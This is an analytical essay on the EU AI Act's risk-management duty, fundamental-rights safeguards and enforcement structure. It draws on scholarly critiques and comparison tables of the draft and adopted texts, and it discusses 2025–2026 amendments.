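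Chamberlain's 2022 article, which compares the proposal with tort law, helps explain why the legislators did not leave such cases to the courts. A judge assessing negligence considers similar factors, but only after the damage and in the particular case. Chamberlain accepts that this is too late for AI, since a harmful system could be in wide use before anyone brought a claim. Chamberlain finds the high-risk category closer to strict liability, under which those who run dangerous but useful activities, such as railways or blasting with dynamite, pay for the damage even if they were careful. The reasoning is similar, but the results are less alike. If the software company only had to compensate the 10 applicants, it would save money by paying them €50,000 and leaving out the control. Article 9 can instead require it to prevent the refusals.

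### Should companies do the weighing?

The loan example also shows what is wrong with letting companies decide what is reasonable. The company would be weighing what it pays for the control against the rights of the applicants who suffer the refusals. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this a strong objection. Even judges, who have the constitutional authority to weigh competing interests, find the task difficult. Engineers would have to do it before anyone had used the system, and their employer would gain whenever they were in doubt and chose the cheaper option. A strict rule like AFAP at least signals that regulators will not tolerate recklessness.

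Their main reply is that AFAP still requires a value judgement. Someone has to decide when to stop reducing risk, but can present that decision as "state of the art" without having to give reasons. A company that has to justify its decision openly is easier to challenge. They also attach two conditions. Cost must count for less than safety, with doubts resolved in favour of caution. Regulators and the people affected must also have a say in what counts as acceptable, through official guidance and better access to standard-setting.

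The reply is a convincing criticism of AFAP, but it defends reasonableness only if the second condition is met, and there is little sign of that so far. The risk management standard is still in development, and how the standards bodies work remains a concern. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission in November to make the process more open.

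The standards might not set a level of acceptable risk. An error rate that is tolerable in a CV filter could be disastrous in a surgical robot, so a general standard might describe the process and leave the threshold to each provider. That would ease the worry about standards bodies deciding for the public, but providers would be making the decision instead.

### Which proposals prevailed

On EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, readers can compare the Commission's draft with Parliament's amendments line by line. Set beside the adopted article, they show that Fraser and Bello y Villarino got part of what they wanted:

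| | 2021 draft | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk for each hazard | "any" | "relevant" | "relevant" |
| Standard of judgement | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible", involving experts and outside stakeholders when relevant | "in as far as technically feasible" |
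| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Part of testing | Not mentioned |
| What the provider must pass on under this article | The residual risks | The residual risks and the reasons for accepting them | Required safety information, but no express duty to pass on the residual risks or the reasons |

Article 9 now says "technically feasible" instead of AFAP, rather than adopting "reasonably judged" or ALARP. The new phrase is not obviously more lenient. The control in the loan example is technically feasible at €300,000, and it would still be at €3 million. Fraser and Bello y Villarino knew about this problem but accepted Parliament's phrase because other parts of the same draft would have softened it. Legislators then dropped two of the clearest of those parts, the word "reasonably" and the weighing of benefits.

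The final text keeps some softer language. Measures must be "appropriate and targeted", and providers must strike "an appropriate balance" in implementing them. Article 9(3), which comes from the Council, limits the whole duty to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A company could argue from these passages that cost matters. An authority could reply that Parliament proposed an explicit reasonableness test for residual risk, which the final text omits. Both arguments are plausible, and no court has decided between them.

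The clearest loss is in the safeguards against companies' self-interest. Parliament would have involved outside stakeholders and required providers to share their reasons with deployers. Article 9 as adopted includes neither measure, so the objection to companies weighing other people's rights is stronger against the adopted Act than against the draft that Fraser and Bello y Villarino supported.

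### Teichmann's reading of the final text

The earlier debate was about what the law should require, whereas Fabian Teichmann interprets the law as adopted in his 2026 article on residual harm. He reads Article 9(5) as an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, under which a provider must keep reducing risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate. He fits the whole Act into this scheme, with banned practices as intolerable risks, high-risk systems as tolerable if their providers have reduced the risk far enough, and lower-risk systems as broadly acceptable.

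If he is right, Fraser and Bello y Villarino got their second choice after all. But the words "reasonably practicable" and "grossly disproportionate" do not appear in Article 9, so his reading needs more support than he gives it. He also treats "as far as possible", which still appears in Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, as a synonym for ALARP, although the Commission rejected that interpretation for medical devices in 2010. His case is stronger for Article 9(5), because legislators removed the disputed phrase from it.

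Two of Teichmann's other points are useful even to someone who rejects the ALARP reading. The first is that the acceptable level of risk falls over time. He discusses an AI system that balances the load on an electricity grid and could, very rarely, cause a power cut. The provider can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable while nobody knows how to prevent this, but not once the problem has been solved in similar systems.

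The other is that the law may forbid some residual harm regardless of what it would cost to remove. Teichmann thinks remaining bias that leads to systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable, because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. In the loan example, it would therefore matter who the 10 rejected applicants are. If the errors fall on people at random, the company can argue that €300,000 is too much. If they fall mainly on applicants of one ethnic origin, it would probably have to remove the bias or stop selling the software, whatever multiple a regulator chose for gross disproportion.

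## Can product-safety law protect fundamental rights, and who enforces it?

Teichmann suggests that a provider has to remove systematic discrimination whatever it costs, which would mean that some harms do not fit into a calculation of acceptable risk. Ebers goes further in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He supports risk-based rules for AI in general but considers them a poor way to protect fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment.

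### Ebers's objection

The EU had to fit the protection of rights into Article 114, its power to remove barriers to trade. Ebers expects this to fail because the main aim of a law based on that power is to open and shape a market. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gives some reason to doubt his prediction. It also rested on the internal-market power, yet it gave people the right to see and correct the data that organisations held about them. Legislators can therefore write individual rights into a market law. They may not do so, however, because Article 114 requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in health, safety, the environment and consumer affairs, but does not mention fundamental rights.

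He also argues that violating a right is not a matter of degree, because an activity is either legal or illegal. He relies on the legal scholars Yeung and Bygrave, who accept that violations differ in scale and in how much blame they deserve, but deny that anyone can easily rank them from trivial to serious.

Courts do weigh most rights, however. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a law to limit a right if it leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. A court asks whether the measure can achieve the aim, whether a milder one would work, and whether the burden on the person outweighs the benefit. If the police scan faces in a crowd to find a missing child, the answer may depend on questions of degree, such as how many people they scan and how long they keep the images.

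That concession narrows the claim, but important differences remain. Once a court has weighed the rights and found that an employer discriminated, the employer cannot defend the discrimination as an acceptable residual risk. Some rights, such as the prohibition of torture, cannot be weighed at all. Whoever interferes with a right may also have to justify the interference to an independent judge, whereas most providers of Annex III systems make the first assessment of their own products' residual risk.

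Reducing the risk of a violation is still useful, just as a better lock makes a burglary less likely even though a burglary either happens or does not. According to recital 63 of the Act, the high-risk label does not mean that using a system is lawful under other laws, so an employer whose CV filter meets every requirement of the Act can still lose a discrimination case. Ebers's argument shows that the Act cannot replace the law on rights, but not that risk rules are unsuited to protecting rights.

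Finally, he objects that risk analysis measures effects on society as a whole, so a good total can hide serious harm to a few people. In an invented example, a CV filter assesses 10,000 applicants, 200 of whom have gaps in their work history because of a disability. The old version wrongly rejects 2 per cent of all applicants, or 200 people. The new version wrongly rejects only 158 people in total, but that includes 30 per cent of the disabled group and 1 per cent of everyone else.

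Old version: (9,800 × 2%) + (200 × 2%) = 196 + 4 = 200 wrongful rejections

New version: (9,800 × 1%) + (200 × 30%) = 98 + 60 = 158 wrongful rejections

The new version makes 42 fewer mistakes, but a disabled applicant is now 15 times as likely to suffer one. The Act partly guards against this. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and Article 13 requires them, where appropriate, to tell deployers how the system performs for particular groups. A provider that did both properly should discover the 30 per cent, but the Act does not specify which of the two versions is acceptable.

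### Two legal traditions in one law

Writing outside the journal, Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, call the Act a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection. They warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions, and they analyse the difficulty through three themes:

- The pacing problem is the tendency of law to fall behind technology.
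- The regulatory lens is the legal category through which lawmakers look at a technology, which affects which problems they notice.
- Institutional path dependence is the tendency of institutions to keep working in the way they always have.

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the late addition of the chapter on general-purpose models illustrates the pacing problem. Product-safety law assumes that a product has a specific use, which these models lack.

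Under product-safety law, a CV filter is a product with a maker, a purpose and defects that a tester can look for before sale. Its threat to equal treatment, however, depends on how a particular employer uses it on a particular applicant after the sale. Path dependence makes this mismatch harder to correct, because an authority that has spent decades inspecting toys and lifts knows how to find a faulty brake but may never have had to decide whether a difference in treatment was justified.

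The Act is usually compared with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives individuals rights they can use against the organisations that process their data. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the Act protects human rights less effectively because it moved away from that model. The Act does differ from the GDPR in this respect, but not completely, because legislators added some rights and duties of this kind during the negotiations.

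### How the rights safeguards entered the Act

Palmiotto (2025) studies those negotiations in *The AI Act Roller Coaster* using process tracing, a method of following a decision through its stages and looking for what caused each change. She examines the positions of the Commission, the Council and Parliament before and during the trilogues, the closed talks in which the three institutions settle a final text.

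Palmiotto finds that the trilogues were the turning point for fundamental rights. Parliament succeeded in adding safeguards overall, but the Council had the most influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. She attributes this to member states' reluctance to give the EU authority over matters they see as central to national sovereignty. In an earlier talk, summarised in Hertie School's *Fundamental rights protection in the AI Act*, she also describes how the institutions moved from seeing AI as a product in the internal market towards a view closer to the GDPR's concern with rights.

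The official texts fit her account:

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment by deployers | None | None | Nearly all high-risk systems | Mainly public services, credit scoring, and life and health insurance |
| Right to an explanation of a decision | None | None | Yes | Yes, for most Annex III uses |
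| Listed use that poses little risk | Still high-risk | Exempt if its output is "purely accessory" to a decision | Exempt, but the provider must notify an authority, which can object | Exempt if the provider finds that it meets one of four conditions |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions | Banned, with wider exceptions | Banned | Banned, with exceptions |
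| National security | No general exemption | Exempt | No general exemption | Exempt |

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act* records that civil-rights groups heavily criticised the Council's changes on policing, migration and biometrics, and welcomed Parliament's ban on live facial recognition. The final Act did not keep the ban in that form.

The impact assessment requirement became weaker before the Act was adopted. *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) reports that Parliament introduced it in 2023 as an extra duty for deployers. Deployers would have needed a detailed plan for mitigating the harm they identified, and would have had to refrain from using the system if they could not produce one. Under Article 27 as adopted, the deployer describes how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how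 humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

A public hospital that uses a CV filter to sort job applications must assess the effect on applicants' rights, but most private employers that use the same filter, such as a supermarket chain, need not. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises the imbalance between providers, who must consider rights for every high-risk system, and deployers, only some of whom must do so. It adds that other EU and national law on fundamental rights can still justify wider use of such assessments. The limited scope is hard to defend on grounds of risk, since rejection harms an applicant as much whether the employer is public or private.

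The adopted Act also omits a check on the exemption for low-risk uses. Parliament wanted an authority to have three months to object to a provider's claim that its system was harmless. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing even the registration of exempt systems, but legislators dropped that idea, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

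Public registration also has a large gap. Public authorities must enter the high-risk systems they use in the EU database, along with a summary of their impact assessment. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) criticises the exemption of private deployers and the carve-out for law enforcement and migration. Law enforcement and migration systems go into a section the public cannot see. A journalist could look up the software a city uses to allocate benefits, but not what a border agency uses to assess asylum seekers.

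### Who does what

These safeguards depend on authorities that are willing and able to enforce them. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, describe the bodies involved:

| Body | Members | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Staff of the Commission's digital department | Supervises general-purpose models and helps prepare the Commission's guidelines and decisions |
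| AI Board | One representative from each member state | Advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities |
| Advisory Forum | Companies, civil-society groups and academics | Gives the Commission and the Board technical advice and stakeholders' views |
| Scientific Panel | Independent experts | Develops tests for general-purpose models and alerts the AI Office to systemic risks |
| Notifying authorities | National officials | Approve and monitor notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some systems before sale |
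| Market surveillance authorities | National officials | Check systems on the market, with access to documents, data and, if necessary, source code |

Novelli and colleagues worry about the AI Office's independence. It has no legal personality, the Commission's digital department sets its priorities, and the Commission itself takes the binding decisions. Outsiders may find it hard to learn what advice the Office gave, because EU rules on access to documents protect commercial interests broadly. Novelli and colleagues would prefer a separate agency like the European Medicines Agency, with power to issue binding decisions that companies could challenge in court.

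They acknowledge that such an agency could become isolated or pursue its own aims, but answer that, in practice, EU agencies stay close to the Commission department responsible for their field. This closeness eases the concern, but it also suggests that separation would bring less independence than they hope for.

Their more serious concern is that the AI Board cannot overrule a national authority. Its counterpart under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board, can settle disputes with binding rulings. That power became important because Ireland's regulator supervises many of the big technology companies and other authorities disagreed with its decisions. Novelli and colleagues fear that governments in countries where democracy is weakening could use biometric surveillance against protesters without anyone at EU level correcting them.

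In March 2025 Hungary changed its law to allow live facial recognition against protesters, including people attending Budapest Pride, and for minor offences. In *One year of the AI Act*, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, considers this incompatible with the Act and criticises EU lawmakers for not intervening. A stronger Board might have helped, but its members represent national governments, which may be reluctant to outvote one another. The Commission can already take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law, so a lack of powers does not fully explain the inaction.

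Novelli and colleagues also want to merge the Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel to avoid duplicated work. This is their least convincing proposal, because the Panel's value lies in its independence from the companies it helps to assess, and they describe the Forum as a kind of institutionalised lobbying. Their fallback, a joint annual report from two separate bodies, would save some work without risking the Panel's independence.

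At national level, Novelli and colleagues point out that providers pay the notified bodies that assess them, and that these bodies often outsource the work. Providers might also look for the most lenient body. Market surveillance authorities with small budgets could take much longer to investigate than well-funded ones. To improve coordination, Novelli and colleagues propose an EU hub that would bring all the relevant regulators together and a unit in the AI Office that would collect good and bad practices. They cite Italy's data protection authority, which suspended ChatGPT while its counterparts elsewhere in the EU did not.

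### A refused loan under two laws

Ebers sees a related danger in the number of laws that apply to the same system. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of an AI credit score. If the decision was fully automated, the applicant can demand human intervention and meaningful information about the logic behind it under the GDPR. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the applicant can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if an employee made the final decision.

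A data protection authority enforces the GDPR right, while a financial supervisor will normally check the bank's compliance with the Act. Ebers warns of duplicate procedures, contradictory findings and, in the worst case, two fines for the same facts, which could breach the Charter's rule against double punishment. He wants the Commission to clarify in guidelines which authority leads.

The overlap in this example is smaller than he suggests, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. Article 86 also helps the applicant, because a bank could avoid the GDPR right by having an employee genuinely review each score, but it would still have to give an explanation under the Act.

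The applicant can also complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 85 of the final text gives this right to anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement, though Novelli and colleagues had thought the Act unclear on this point. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, a study of AI in medicine, confirms that the right exists but finds that the Act otherwise gives ordinary people very little part in preventing harm. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act, unlike the GDPR, does not expressly let the applicant go to court if the authority does nothing. The applicant has to rely on other laws for compensation. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung (2025) criticise this weak redress, especially because the Act leaves so many central decisions to providers.

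Article 77 also allows national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, to demand the documentation that the Act requires. An equality body could use it to find out whether the bank's system refuses women more often than men with similar finances, which a single applicant could hardly prove. Member states had to name these bodies by 2 November 2024. Paolucci, in *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*, writes that many did so, at least in part, but that Italy did not.

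### Enforcement in late 2026

The deadline for naming notifying and market surveillance authorities was 2 August 2025, and many countries missed it. Those that have named authorities chose different models. Spain created a new agency to supervise AI. Italy gave the work to two existing agencies, for digital administration and for cybersecurity, in a law of September 2025. Novelli and colleagues had recommended a third model for Germany, a team of lawyers and computer scientists inside an existing regulator, such as the banking or telecoms networks regulator. They reasoned that a new agency takes time to set up and may not know the industries it supervises, while an existing one may look only at its own sector.

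The 2026 amendments dealt with overlapping laws mainly for products. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that talks between Parliament and the Council broke down in the spring while the centre-right group in Parliament was pressing for lighter rules on industrial AI. The later compromise on machinery did little to reduce the overlap for the bank in the loan example.

The amendments also concern the powers of the AI Office. The original Act let the Office supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model. In 2025, the Commission proposed to make the Office solely responsible for most of these systems and to add AI built into very large online platforms and search engines (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). A Council of the European Union working paper from the 2026 negotiations keeps both groups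 and clarifies the Office's powers as a market surveillance authority. Central supervision of these systems reduces the risk that one lenient national regulator decides for the whole EU. However, it gives more work to the body whose independence Novelli and colleagues question, and it does not cover police use of facial recognition in Hungary.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. The impact assessment requirement will not apply until December 2027, when the other high-risk rules for Annex III uses also take effect. Novelli and colleagues object that exempting systems already on the market by then favours established companies over newcomers and conflicts with the principles of product-safety law.
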